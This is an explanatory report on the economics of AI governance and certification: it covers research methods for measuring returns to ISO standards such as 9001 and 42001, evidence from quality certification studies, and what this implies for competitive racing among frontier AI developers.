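# Does investment in AI governance pay off for firms, and what follows for racing

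## AI governance spending, certification and the race between AI companies

AI governance is the people, rules, tests and audits with which a company controls the risks of the AI it builds or uses. The costs include salaries for staff who assess risks, engineers' time for testing and fees for outside auditors. Advocates often argue that this spending pays for itself by winning customers' trust or preventing accidents. If they are right, companies will invest substantially in safety even when no law requires it. If they are wrong or only partly right, a careful company bears a cost that its careless rivals avoid. This disadvantage matters most among the few companies competing to train the most capable AI models.

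There is little direct evidence on whether AI governance pays off for firms. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies try to build and use AI responsibly. Researchers relied on interviews in 106 of them and ran controlled experiments in two. Responsible AI work had become more professional and toolkits more common, but staff still lacked training and support from their own organisations. These findings provide little evidence about profit. Better data exist for older kinds of certification, because companies have held certificates for quality, workplace safety and information security long enough for researchers to follow their profits, injuries and share prices.

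### What the money buys

A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications, for example, first needs a manager who answers for the system and staff who know enough to check it. It also needs an inventory of its AI systems, with the data, software and computers that each one depends on. Its risk assessment should cover what could go wrong, how likely that is and how badly it would hurt the bank and its applicants. Before release, engineers test the system, perhaps on old applications whose outcome the bank knows. After release, they monitor it and keep logs, since a system that worked on last year's applicants may do worse on this year's. The bank also needs a plan for incidents, including who tells the customers, and it may pay an outside auditor to check all of this.

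How much a company spends on AI governance, and what return it can hope for, depends on its place in the AI business. At a bank that only uses AI, a bad system mostly harms the bank's own finances and its applicants. A software company that sells a loan-screening product to fifty banks has to convince buyers who cannot see how the product works, and evidence of care may win it sales. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. They may supply the model inside that product, in which case a fault in the model can affect all fifty banks.

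Frontier AI developers also spend money on governance measures that a bank never would, such as safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use these frameworks to set out how they will test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. The promised responses range from tighter security to stopping work. Under the OpenAI framework in the report's comparison, if a model reached the "critical" level, the company would have to halt further development until its safeguards met the required standard.

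The main drawback of a promise like that is delay. A bank that launches its loan screener a month late loses a month of savings, while a frontier developer with the same delay may lose its customers to a competitor.

### How certification works

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages an area such as quality or safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the best-known ones. According to ISO's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), such a standard can be generic, meaning that any organisation can apply it. For example, a bakery and a shipyard can both be certified to the same standard.

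The company starts by preparing documents. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI, for example, top management writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and sets the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the standard's text. Staff assess risks against those criteria and choose controls, the measures that keep a risk in check. They then write a "statement of applicability", which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including some and leaving out others. The company must then run the system and keep records. It audits itself at planned intervals, reports the results to top management and corrects whatever failed.

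ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Certification bodies separate from ISO issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies vouch for these certifiers, but a certifier may operate without accreditation.

Certifiers follow a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, a guide from the American standards institute, it governs certificates for quality, workplace safety and information security alike. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), an accreditation body's summary, gives the sequence:

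- In stage 1, auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for a full audit.
- In stage 2, they go on site to interview staff, watch the work and examine records. Where practice departs from a requirement they record a "nonconformity". The company must find the cause itself, because the auditor may not suggest one.
- The company has to resolve major nonconformities before it gets the certificate. For minor ones a plan is enough. People who took no part in the audit make the decision.
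- Auditors return for surveillance audits in the first and second years, and for a renewal audit in the third, before the certificate expires.

Certification audits are a real but limited check. Auditors look only at samples and must include a disclaimer about this in their report. They agree the dates with the company in advance. They consider whether the management system can keep the company within the law, but IAS notes that the audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

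Four standards matter for the evidence on returns.

- ISO 9001 covers quality: whether a company can consistently supply what its customers and the law require. ISO (2026) launched a new edition on 16 September 2026, so research on the effects of certification concerns earlier editions.
- ISO 45001 covers workplace safety, meaning how an employer finds hazards and prevents injury and illness. It appeared in 2018 as the successor to OHSAS 18001, which had the same purpose.
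- ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, which means keeping data confidential, intact and available. (The IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's partner in standards for information technology.)
- ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI, both for companies that provide it and for companies that use it. ISO/IEC (2023) present it as the world's first management-system standard for AI, and it is too young for anyone to know much about its effects.

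All four certify a process rather than an outcome. In their joint *IAF ISO Communique Expected Outcomes ISO 9001*, ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of accreditation bodies, state that the standard sets requirements for the management system, not for the products, and that a certificate does not imply a superior product.

With AI, the gap between process and outcome may be wider still, because the company sets its own risk criteria and need not adopt every control in the standard's annex. Two lenders could hold the same certificate even if one tolerates five times as many wrongful refusals as the other. Still, under the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, a company must assess how its system could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse, and designated managers must approve the risks that remain. A company that does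 this honestly will probably catch some problems it would otherwise have missed. Researchers have to measure whether it catches enough to reduce accidents or raise profits.

### How the spending could earn money

Certification can most obviously pay off by increasing sales. Buyers often cannot judge for themselves how careful a supplier is, and IAF's *What are the expected outcomes for accredited certification to ISO 9001* (2021) describes how companies and governments use certificates to select suppliers and decide who may tender for a contract. The effect on sales is stronger in regulated markets. ISO notes that certification is a legal or contractual requirement in some industries, and a company without it cannot compete there.

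A firm can gain from better operations without being certified. A bank that tests its loan screener properly makes fewer bad loans and spends less time repairing its records, whether or not any outsider knows about the tests. The source of the gain matters when interpreting the evidence, because a company might increase sales with a superficial governance system that satisfies the auditor, but the system has to work to improve operations.

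Governance can also prevent losses. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives the example of BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements and took $105 billion off its market value. The return on safety spending also depends on how likely the accident was and how much the spending would have reduced that likelihood.

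The last route runs through insurers and investors, who may charge a safer company less. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe owners of commercial buildings who put on new roofs, among other changes, to bring down rising premiums. For investors they use a standard formula for the value of a risky project:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation (how widely possible returns spread around the expected return), and λ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. RAV, the risk-adjusted value, is the guaranteed sum the investor would accept in place of the uncertain return.

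Suppose an AI project has an expected return of $10 million and a standard deviation of $6 million, and λ is 0.5. Its value is 10 − 0.5 × 6 = $7 million. If the company spends $0.5 million on governance, and this only reduces the standard deviation to $4 million, the value becomes 9.5 − 0.5 × 4 = $7.5 million, so the spending pays off. But Moreira Tomei and colleagues observe that λ is low when investors are excited about AI. With λ at 0.1, the project is worth $9.4 million without the governance and $9.1 million with it. The same spending therefore lowers the project's value during a boom, when companies are building fastest.

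### Private return, externality and racing

The economics are easier to see at a newspaper than at an AI company. Suppose a newspaper hires fact-checkers at $50,000 a year each. They catch errors, so the paper pays fewer libel settlements and keeps more subscribers. That gain is the *private return*, the part of the benefit that goes to the company making the investment.

Suppose a newspaper can hire fact-checkers for $50,000 a year each. The first saves it $200,000 a year, the second $120,000, the third $60,000, the fourth $15,000 and the fifth $5,000. All five together cost $250,000 and save $400,000, but a newspaper that cares only about profit would hire just three. With the fourth, the *marginal return*, the gain from the last unit of spending, falls below the cost. A study can therefore find a good average return on governance without showing how much governance a company will choose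 to buy.

Some errors hurt people who have no dealings with the newspaper. If it falsely reports that a shop is about to close, customers stay away and the shop's staff lose their jobs. The newspaper's accounts don't include this harm unless the staff sue and win. The harm is an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. The fourth fact-checker might well be worth hiring if we counted those harms too.

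AI has the same problem, and Bengio and colleagues treat it as a market failure. Their example is a system that lets people create sexual images of someone without consent. The victim suffers the harm, and the developer's price does not reflect it. They argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace". Liability law could make companies pay for some of the harm. They are unsure whether existing law can do that for AI, since a victim may struggle to connect the harm to a particular design choice, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for risk-adjusted value also uses a private expected return, which leaves out externalities unless the analyst adds them.

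*Racing* is a separate problem, in which AI companies develop faster, or with less care, than they would jointly choose, because being ahead brings a reward. Fast development alone is not racing, since the companies might all have chosen that speed together. For example, if two newspapers get the same tip, each would gladly spend a day checking it if the other did the same. But the first to publish wins the readers, so both publish within the hour, taking a risk that neither would have chosen if they could have agreed to wait.

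People who study AI companies disagree about whether competition makes those companies more or less careful about safety. Moreira Tomei and colleagues think that governance and profit can align. They argue that business customers hold back from AI because they cannot judge its risks, and that some AI suppliers have had to offer unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses) to keep up their sales. A supplier that can show its product is safer should therefore have an advantage. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. Bengio and colleagues stress that a company risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor if it delays a release for more testing.

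The two claims can both be true. A software company may win a hospital's business with a certificate while a frontier developer cuts its testing short because a rival is about to release a model. Both can also be true of a single company, if the first million dollars of safety work brings in customers and the tenth million only slows it down. The evidence therefore needs to show how much of the benefit of each additional dollar of safety spending returns to the company doing the spending, and whether that outweighs what it loses by being slower than its rivals, rather than just whether safety pays off overall.

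## How researchers measure whether certification pays

Suppose a machine-tool maker gains a quality certificate and its profits rise the next year. The certificate may have helped, or the whole industry may have had a good year. To tell these apart, researchers have to estimate how the company would have done without the certificate, which nobody can observe. Many of them use an *event study*, which compares a company's results around an event with the results expected without it. Some event studies use share prices over a few days, and others use company accounts over several years. Other researchers follow thousands of companies and pair those that become certified with similar ones that do not.

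### Share prices over a few days

If investors learn something new about a company's future profits, its share price should move almost at once. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the standard way to measure that movement. The researcher first takes a period before the event, often 120 or 250 trading days, and estimates how the share normally moves with the market:

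R = α + β · Rm

Here R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the market's return. β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is the return we would expect on a day when the market stands still. The *abnormal return* (AR) is the part of the price change that this relation does not explain:

AR = R − (α + β · Rm)

The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over the days around the event, then averages the total over all the companies in the sample.

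Suppose the machine-tool maker has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day it announces its certificate, the market rises by 1 percent, so we would expect its share price to rise by 1.2 percent. It rises by 2 percent, an abnormal return of 0.8 percent. The next day the market falls by 0.5 percent, so we would expect the share price to fall by 0.6 percent. It falls by only 0.3 percent, an abnormal return of 0.3 percent. The abnormal returns for the two days add up to 1.1 percent. If the company was worth $500 million before the announcement, investors have raised their estimate of its value by about $5.5 million.

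This method only picks up surprises. MacKinlay illustrates it with 600 earnings announcements by 30 large US companies. When earnings beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5 percent, the shares had an average abnormal return of almost 1 percent that day. When earnings came in close to the forecast, the price barely moved. Shares in companies about to beat their forecasts had already gained about 1 percent over the previous 20 days, so investors had guessed some of the good news early.

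Investors can probably predict a certificate more easily than earnings, because a company may spend a year preparing for it in full view of its customers. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) defines the event date as the day the market first learns the news, which could be the day a company says it will seek a certificate. If a study finds no effect on the day of the award, the certificate may be worthless, or investors may have priced it in months earlier.

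Small effects also take many companies to detect. MacKinlay calculates that if abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percent, a study of 20 companies has a one-in-five chance of detecting a true gain of 0.5 percent, and would need more than 60 companies for an even chance. Longer windows add noise. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) show in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* that longer windows also add bias, because any error in the model of normal returns builds up over the months. Volatile markets make the bias worse. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a study that had found large gains for politically connected companies during the 2008 financial crisis. The gains disappeared when they used a *synthetic control*, a mix of other shares that had moved in the same way before the event. They still consider the traditional method reliable for short windows when the timing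 of the event is close to random.

### Company accounts over several years

An operating study waits for the results to appear in the company's accounts. The usual measure is *return on assets*, which is operating income divided by total assets. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005), in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, used it to study the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001. *Abnormal performance* (AP) is the certified company's change minus the change at similar companies without the certificate:

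AP = (P₁ − P₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

P is the certified company's performance, C is its comparison group's performance, 0 marks the base year and 1 marks a later year.

Suppose return on assets rises from 15 to 18 percent at our machine-tool maker and from 15 to 16 percent at a similar company with no certificate. Abnormal performance is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. On assets of $200 million, that is an extra $4 million of operating income a year. The formula would also give 2 points if the machine-tool maker had stayed at 15 percent while the other company fell to 13, so positive abnormal performance doesn't mean a company improved.

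In their main comparison, Corbett and colleagues looked for an uncertified company in the same industry that had between half and twice the certified company's assets and a return on assets within 10 percent of its own. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, instead used the median of a group of companies, on average 28 for each certified one. They applied the same formula to safety, replacing return on assets with violations of safety rules per 10,000 employees.

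Operating studies measure actual profits rather than investors' expectations. But many other things can affect a company's profits over four or five years, so the reliability of the result depends on the quality of the comparison.

### Matched panels and difference-in-differences

With data on enough companies, researchers can match on more than industry, size and profit. Javorcik and Sawada, in *The ISO 9000 Certification*, had accounts for 38,495 Slovenian companies, of which 668 gained a certificate. From each company's sales, exports, profits and other characteristics, they estimated the probability that it would become certified in the following year. They then paired each certified company with an uncertified one that had nearly the same probability, in the same industry and year, and applied *difference-in-differences*:

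Effect = average (Y₁ − Y₀) at certified companies − average (Y₁ − Y₀) at their matches

Y is the outcome, for example the logarithm of sales. At the certified companies, log sales rose from 13.68 in the year before certification to 14.02 three years after it, a gain of 0.34. At their matches, log sales fell from 13.56 to 13.53. The effect is 0.34 − (−0.03) = 0.37, which means the certified companies' sales were about 45 percent higher than we would expect without certification.

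The calculation is the same as for abnormal performance, and so is the main assumption, *parallel trends*, which is that the average gap between the two groups would have stayed constant without certification (*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, 2026). This assumption allows certified companies to start out larger or more profitable than their matches, as long as they were not already following a different trend.

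Many researchers skip the pairing and run a single regression on all companies and years. The estimate can be wrong when companies get certified at different times, because the regression then compares newly certified companies with some that were certified earlier. Suppose a newly certified company gains 1 point from certification over two years, while one certified earlier is still benefiting and gains 2. In this comparison, certification appears to have lowered the first company's result by 1 point, although both companies gained from it.

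In *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, Proserpio (2026) re-estimated 355 results from 40 papers with two newer methods that avoid the problem. The sign flipped in 25 percent of comparisons with one method and 18 percent with the other. Many of those estimates were imprecise, and only 10 and 7 percent of comparisons had both opposite signs and a significant difference between the old and new estimates. The problem is smaller when a large group of companies never adopts. Javorcik and Sawada's matched estimates should be fairly safe from it because they compare certified companies with ones that remained uncertified.

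### What can go wrong, and how researchers check

The most obvious source of error is a *selection effect*, a difference between certified and uncertified companies that exists because better companies choose to be certified. In the Slovenian data, a typical certified company sold about 45 times as much as a typical uncertified one. When Javorcik and Sawada compared each company's sales with its own earlier sales and accounted for changes in its industry, the difference shrank to about 32 percent, so nearly all of the raw gap came from something other than the certificate.

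Matching and before-and-after comparisons account for differences between companies that researchers can observe, and for hidden differences that stay fixed over time. They can't separate the effect of a certificate from the effects of other changes made at the same time, as when a new chief executive seeks a certificate and replaces the old machines in the same year. Javorcik and Sawada checked whether certified companies had invested more than their matches, and found that they had not. But they concede that they can't rule out a lucrative contract that arrived at the same time as the certificate or required it.

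Companies typically spend 6 to 18 months preparing for an audit and may become more efficient in the process. A study that starts in the year of the award will miss those gains, so Corbett and colleagues and Lo and colleagues both set the base year two years before the certificate. A company may have been pulling ahead of its rivals even before that, so both teams also calculated abnormal performance from the third year before the certificate to the second, when it should be about zero. Lo and colleagues found no significant change. Corbett and colleagues found a clear gain with one of their control groups and weak signs of one with two others, which they judged too small to explain the later results. This test is useful but incomplete, because parallel trends is an assumption about how certified companies would have performed afterwards without the certificate. According to *Valid Inference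 when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025), researchers can't test that assumption at all when everyone adopts at once, and can test it only partly when adoption is staggered.

The choice of control group can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Certified companies tend to be more profitable than average to begin with, so researchers compare them with uncertified companies that had equally high profits in the base year. Some of those uncertified companies were just lucky that year, and when their profits fall back, the certified companies appear to have gained. Corbett and colleagues saw signs of this when they matched companies on return on assets alone, but not when they also matched on company size. They repeated the analysis with six control groups and found a long-run gain with all six, though the amount varied a lot.

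None of these checks accounts for customers who switch between the two companies. If a certificate wins the machine-tool maker $5 million of sales from the competitor it is matched with, the comparison adds the competitor's loss to the maker's gain. The study will report an effect of $10 million, twice what the certified company gained, even though total sales haven't changed.

Other news can also distort a share-price study, such as when a company announces its certificate along with its quarterly results. Researchers therefore measure price changes over a short window and drop companies with other big announcements. Across many companies and dates, the remaining unrelated news should roughly cancel out. In studies that cover several years, a second certificate can distort the results in a similar way. Lo and colleagues controlled for quality and environmental certificates from the same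 period when they analysed which companies gained most.

Companies can also drop out of the data. Corbett and colleagues had data on 554 companies in the year they were certified but only 147 three years later, partly because the data ended in 1997. Javorcik and Sawada needed records from the year before certification through the third year after it, and only 234 of their 668 companies had them. Lo and colleagues repeated their analysis without four companies that had left the stock exchange and reached the same conclusions.

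Researchers do better to treat company survival as a separate result. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, did this for nearly 1,000 companies in California and found that those with ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than similar companies without it. Their growth figures cover only the survivors. If the weakest uncertified companies had already closed, the remaining comparison group was unusually strong, and the study may understate the benefit of certification.

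A certificate often covers a single site, while accounts cover the whole company. If a plant with a twentieth of a company's assets raises its return on assets by 4 percentage points, the company's return rises by only 0.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Corbett and colleagues note that this makes their tests conservative. An effect that shows up anyway is more credible, but a study that finds none tells us little about whether certification pays for large companies.

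For injuries, researchers can avoid the problem by measuring at the workplace. In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) followed 13,102 workplaces. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) also measured below the company level. They combined certifiers' records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, as described in their working paper, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?* Profit figures for a single site are much harder to get.

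Finally, journals may prefer studies that find an effect, and researchers may prefer to report the specifications that show one. Corbett and colleagues had six measures of performance, six control groups and 13 time periods, which makes 468 possible estimates. They published all of them in an appendix, where a less careful team could have reported only the best five. This is the right check within one study. Across studies, the publication of null results on ISO 9000 is mildly encouraging. Corbett and colleagues cite share-price and other event studies from Brazil and Spain that found no effect, and a study of Basque companies in which the more profitable ones sought certificates but did not become more profitable afterwards.

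### What a convincing study of AI governance would need

Some of these methods already work for AI. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examines what happened to open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. The researchers matched these projects with similar ones that had not adopted it, checked whether the two groups were already on different trends, and used a method designed for projects that adopt at different times. A study of AI governance could do the same with banks that use AI to screen loans. It would need several years of data from before each bank began its governance work, the dates of that start and of any certificate, and a large group of banks that never began such work.

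A study of bank certification should measure results for each AI system, such as bad loans, wrongful refusals and the cost of repairs, because most of these are hard to detect in a bank's overall profit. Profit also excludes the harm to applicants. The study should record how much each bank spent on AI governance, because comparing banks with and without a certificate gives only the average return, not the return on additional spending.

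An experiment would be the best way to deal with selection effects. Javorcik and Sawada describe one in which researchers gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants outside Mumbai and compared them with other randomly chosen plants. Productivity rose substantially within months. A government or an insurer could offer free help with AI governance to a random half of the companies that apply for it.

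Frontier developers are harder to study because there are so few of them. Suppose all twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025 had listed shares, and each framework raised its company's value by 1 percent. By MacKinlay's figures, a share-price study would have a 41 percent chance of detecting the gain if abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 2 percent, and a 14 percent chance if the standard deviation were 4 percent. For these companies, researchers will probably learn more from individual contracts and customers' choices than from averages across companies.

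## What quality certification did for companies' results

By the end of 2001, organisations had adopted the ISO 9000 quality standards at more than 560,000 sites in 159 countries. Researchers have therefore had far more companies to study than they will have for AI governance for years to come. In the most detailed American evidence, which is drawn from company accounts, certified manufacturers became more profitable than similar uncertified ones. But share prices mostly did not react to the certificates, and it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from certification and how much from the kind of company that seeks it.

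### Profits at American manufacturers

Corbett and colleagues began with a registry of 21,482 certificates that American sites had gained by 1997. The registry and the database of company accounts had no identifier in common, and linking them took more than two years. The researchers were left with 554 listed manufacturers that had usable accounts and a suitable match. They counted years from each company's first certificate, since many companies held several.

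Two years before their first certificate, companies had an average return on assets of 15.7 percent. By three years after it, the median company's return had risen 2.6 percentage points relative to that of its matched company. For a manufacturer with assets of $200 million, that is $5.2 million a year. This gain is net of auditors' fees and staff time, which come out of operating income. The mean gain was higher, at 3.9 points, because some companies did extremely well, so the median is a better guide to what a typical company could expect.

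The estimate depends heavily on which companies are used for comparison. The table gives the median gain in return on assets, in percentage points, measured from two years before certification.

| Comparison companies (all in the same industry) | By the year of certification (554 companies) | Three years after certification (147 companies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company of similar profitability and size | 1.0 | 2.6 |
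| A group of similar profitability and size | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| One company of similar profitability | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| A group of similar profitability | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| One company of similar size | −0.2 | 3.6 |
| A group of similar size | 1.1 | 1.2 |

All six long-run figures are positive and statistically significant, but the largest is four times the smallest. Among the estimates that use a comparison group, matching on profitability alone gives the biggest gain, probably in part because some of the comparison companies had just had a lucky year. Matching on size alone compares strong companies with ordinary ones, since the certified companies started with a return of 15.7 percent and the same-size groups with 10.6 percent. The estimates in the first two rows largely avoid both problems, and they are fairly close to each other.

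Corbett and colleagues found that many certified companies' own returns had barely risen, while the returns of uncertified companies had fallen substantially. They suggest that the certificate was a "qualifying criterion", something a supplier needs to stay in the market, and that it helped companies keep their profits more than increase them. They are cautious about this reading because so many companies drop out of the data in the later years.

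### When the gain arrived

Most of the improvement came before customers had much time to respond to the certificate. In the main comparison, the average company gained 0.6 points in the year before the award and 1.5 in the year of the award. The average changes in the next three years were −0.3, +0.4 and −0.5 points.

The mean gain nevertheless rose from 2.1 points in the year of the award to 3.9 points three years later, mostly because later certifiers, which had gained less, dropped out of the sample. The accounts end in 1997, so only companies certified by 1994 could have three later years of data, and 147 did. Those companies lost an average of 0.5 points in the third year, so they must have been about 4.5 points ahead two years after the award. The average for all 233 companies with data at that stage was only 3.2 points. The rising average therefore doesn't show that a company's advantage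 keeps growing for years after the audit.

### Lower costs and uncertain sales

Lower costs can account for the whole gain. The cost of making the goods started at 63 percent of sales and, by three years after certification, had fallen by an average of 3.3 percent of sales relative to the matched companies. These manufacturers sold about $1.27 of goods a year for every dollar of assets, so saving 3.3 cents per dollar of sales is worth about 4.2 cents per dollar of assets, slightly more than the mean gain of 3.9 points.

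Corbett and colleagues attribute the saving to higher productivity. A company that has to write down its procedures may find that some are obsolete. It should catch defects earlier, when they are cheaper to fix, and it can train new staff from documents instead of relying on a few experienced employees' memory. But costs also fall as a share of sales when prices rise. If a product costs $63 to make and its price goes from $100 to $105, the cost falls from 63 to 60 percent of sales even though production is unchanged. The timing supports the productivity explanation, because the ratio began to fall in the year before certification, when the company had no certificate to show its customers.

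The evidence on sales is weaker. Certified companies' sales grew faster than their matches' by a mean of 3.7 percentage points in the year of the award and 4.9 points in the next. Over the full five years the mean advantage was 22 percent, but the median was 5 percent, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The certified companies' assets were growing too, so they didn't sell more per dollar of assets.

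### Why share prices barely moved

Two studies found no clear overall effect of certification on share prices, although investors should value it if it raises profits this much. McGuire (2005), in *Meta-Standards and Order-Qualifiers*, examined the share prices of 204 companies certified between 1999 and 2002 and found no significant change overall, though small companies gained between 0.63 and 0.85 percent. Aarts and Vos (2001), in *The impact of ISO registration on New Zealand firms' performance*, found no reaction to announcements of certification, and the certified companies later performed below the market average.

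Some earlier share-price studies had similar results, according to the review by Corbett and colleagues. Docking and Dowen found that small American companies' shares rose when they announced their first certificate and that larger companies' shares did not respond. In Spain, Nicolau and Sellers found a gain only on the day of certification.

Small samples are unlikely to explain all of this. If abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 2 percent, a study of 204 companies would detect a true average gain of half a percent about 95 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 4 percent, the chance would still be about 43 percent. Investors more likely learned little from the announcement, or thought the certificate contributed little to the company's profits.

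The American accounts offer some support for the first explanation. Corbett and colleagues also measured Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets, which should rise when investors think better of the management. By the year of certification, the median company's ratio had risen by 0.18 more than its match's. That is about 17 percent of the typical starting value of 1.04, and the 2.6-point gain in return was also about 17 percent of the typical 15.3 percent. So investors seem to have noticed the improvement in profits as it happened, which left them little to react to when the certificate arrived. The Tobin's Q result was less stable than the profit result when the researchers changed the comparison companies.

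### Profits in other samples

The Basque study mentioned earlier most directly challenges the American result. Heras and co-authors found that profitable companies sought certificates but gained no further profit from them. Yet in a separate survey, Basque companies reported substantial operational and financial benefits. This contrast is a good reason to discount surveys, since managers who have spent a year preparing for an audit have a reason to believe it was worthwhile.

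*The Financial Impact of a Withdrawn ISO 9001 Certificate* (Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho, 2016) reviewed previous studies and found that a large majority concluded that certification improves financial performance. But some of those studies relied only on managers' ratings, and many compared certified with uncertified companies without matching them first. The number of positive results is therefore weak evidence that certification caused the improvement, since a selection effect would push most of these studies in the same direction.

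Ferreira, Sinha and Varble (2008), in *Operating And Earnings Performance Of Quality Certified Listed Firms*, studied a wider range of American businesses (448 companies in 42 industries) and called their results mixed. In the two years on either side of certification, net income at the certified companies fell from 4 to 2 cents per dollar of assets. At companies of similar size it fell from 4 cents to nothing, and the industry average went from a profit of 1 cent to a loss of 3. Earnings at certified companies therefore fell by about 2 cents less than in either comparison group, which looks a lot like the pattern among the manufacturers. These are rounded averages, so the true difference could be noticeably smaller or larger.

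Ferreira and colleagues also chose their comparison companies in the year of certification, so they would have missed gains made during preparation. This may partly explain why they found few significant differences when they matched companies on return on assets.

### Better operations or a better signal

Certification can raise profits by making a company run better. It can also raise them through *signalling*, where a company shows buyers a hidden quality by doing something that costs good companies less than bad ones. Suppose certification costs a well-run supplier $50,000, because its procedures are already in order, and a badly run one $300,000. If a certificate brings in $150,000 of extra profit, only the well-run supplier will want one. Buyers can then rely on the certificate as a sign of a well-run supplier, even though it hasn't improved anybody's products.

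There is decent evidence that customers respond to certificates. Terlaak and King argue that ISO 9000 is a signal, and Corbett and colleagues describe the sales growth they found as partly consistent with that view. Javorcik and Sawada's matched comparison in Slovenia, described in the previous section, also showed much faster sales growth at certified companies. Levine and Toffel found that, among surviving companies in California, certified ones grew faster in sales and employment than their uncertified matches. They also found that certified companies were much less likely to close, but this is harder to interpret because companies that expect to close soon are unlikely to seek certification.

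Beck and Walgenbach, in *The economic consequences of ISO 9000 Certification*, studied 931 German mechanical engineering companies and concluded that certification increased sales, with different effects in East and West Germany. They had certification data for only one year. They wanted to match each certified company with a similar uncertified one but could not find enough matches, so they estimated each company's probability of certification and adjusted for that instead. This adjustment helps only to the extent that the probability captures what made some companies more successful, so the evidence is weaker than a matched comparison would have been.

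The share-price results for small companies are also consistent with signalling, since buyers and investors know less about a small company and should learn more from its certificate. But they are consistent with improved operations too, because a certificate for one site covers a much larger part of a small company than of a large one.

The main evidence for internal improvement is that companies' costs fell before they were certified. Corbett and colleagues also cite King and Lenox, who found some evidence that companies with ISO 9000 improved their environmental performance. A quality certificate gives customers no assurance about pollution, so an improvement there suggests that production had changed.

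Companies that lose their certificates should help separate the two explanations. Their sales should fall if customers were buying because of the certificate, but they can keep the benefit if they have learned to work better. Cândido and colleagues followed 143 Portuguese companies that lost their certificates in 2008 and compared them with companies of similar size and profitability. Over the next three years, they found no significant difference in return on assets or in profit per dollar of sales. Only one of their main tests for sales growth came close to significance.

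This is only weak evidence for better operations, because the Portuguese records do not show why each company lost its certificate. A company that was winning contracts with its certificate would probably have kept it, so the companies that let theirs lapse may have been the ones that never gained much from it, through either contracts or better operations. They also lost their certificates at the start of a severe economic crisis, when profits varied for many other reasons and a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

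### Doing more than the auditor requires

If internal improvement matters, companies that take the standard seriously should gain more than those that do just enough to pass. According to Corbett and colleagues, Naveh and Marcus surveyed certified American companies and found that the standard was more valuable to those that went beyond its requirements. This is plausible, but Cândido and colleagues report that the survey measured financial effects by managers' perceptions, and managers who put more into the standard may also be more inclined to praise it.

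Hendricks and Singhal studied winners of awards for total quality management, a broad approach to continuous improvement and defect prevention. According to Corbett and colleagues' account of the study, winning increased share prices and improved operating results in both the short and the long run, and the benefit depended on the type of award. An award is better evidence of an effective programme than a certificate that every qualifying company can get, but it also creates a stronger selection effect, since judges are likely to favour companies that are already doing well.

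The standard itself can also become stricter, as it did in 2000, when ISO replaced the 1994 edition of its quality standard. McGuire found that shares in companies certified to the new edition rose 0.98 to 1.20 percent, significantly more than shares in companies certified to the old one. Investors may have expected the stricter standard to improve operations more, or seen certification as a better signal of a strong company because weak ones would struggle to meet the standard. The companies in his sample were also among the first to hold the new certificate, so part of the gain could have come from being early.

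### What happens once most rivals are certified

A certificate loses value as a signal when every company has one. Suppose two suppliers each sell $20 million of parts, and one gets certified and takes $5 million of sales from the other. The second supplier then gets certified and wins the sales back. Both are back to $20 million in sales, but each now pays for audits. Neither can safely drop its certificate, because it would lose $5 million in sales to the other. Each company therefore has a real private return from certification, even though the two together gain nothing from the signal.

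German engineering had moved some way towards this point by the mid-1990s. Of the 931 companies that Beck and Walgenbach studied, 266 had a certificate in 1996 and another 373 were applying for one. In an earlier German survey that they cite, 70 percent of respondents said "yes" or "partly yes" when asked whether customers expected certification.

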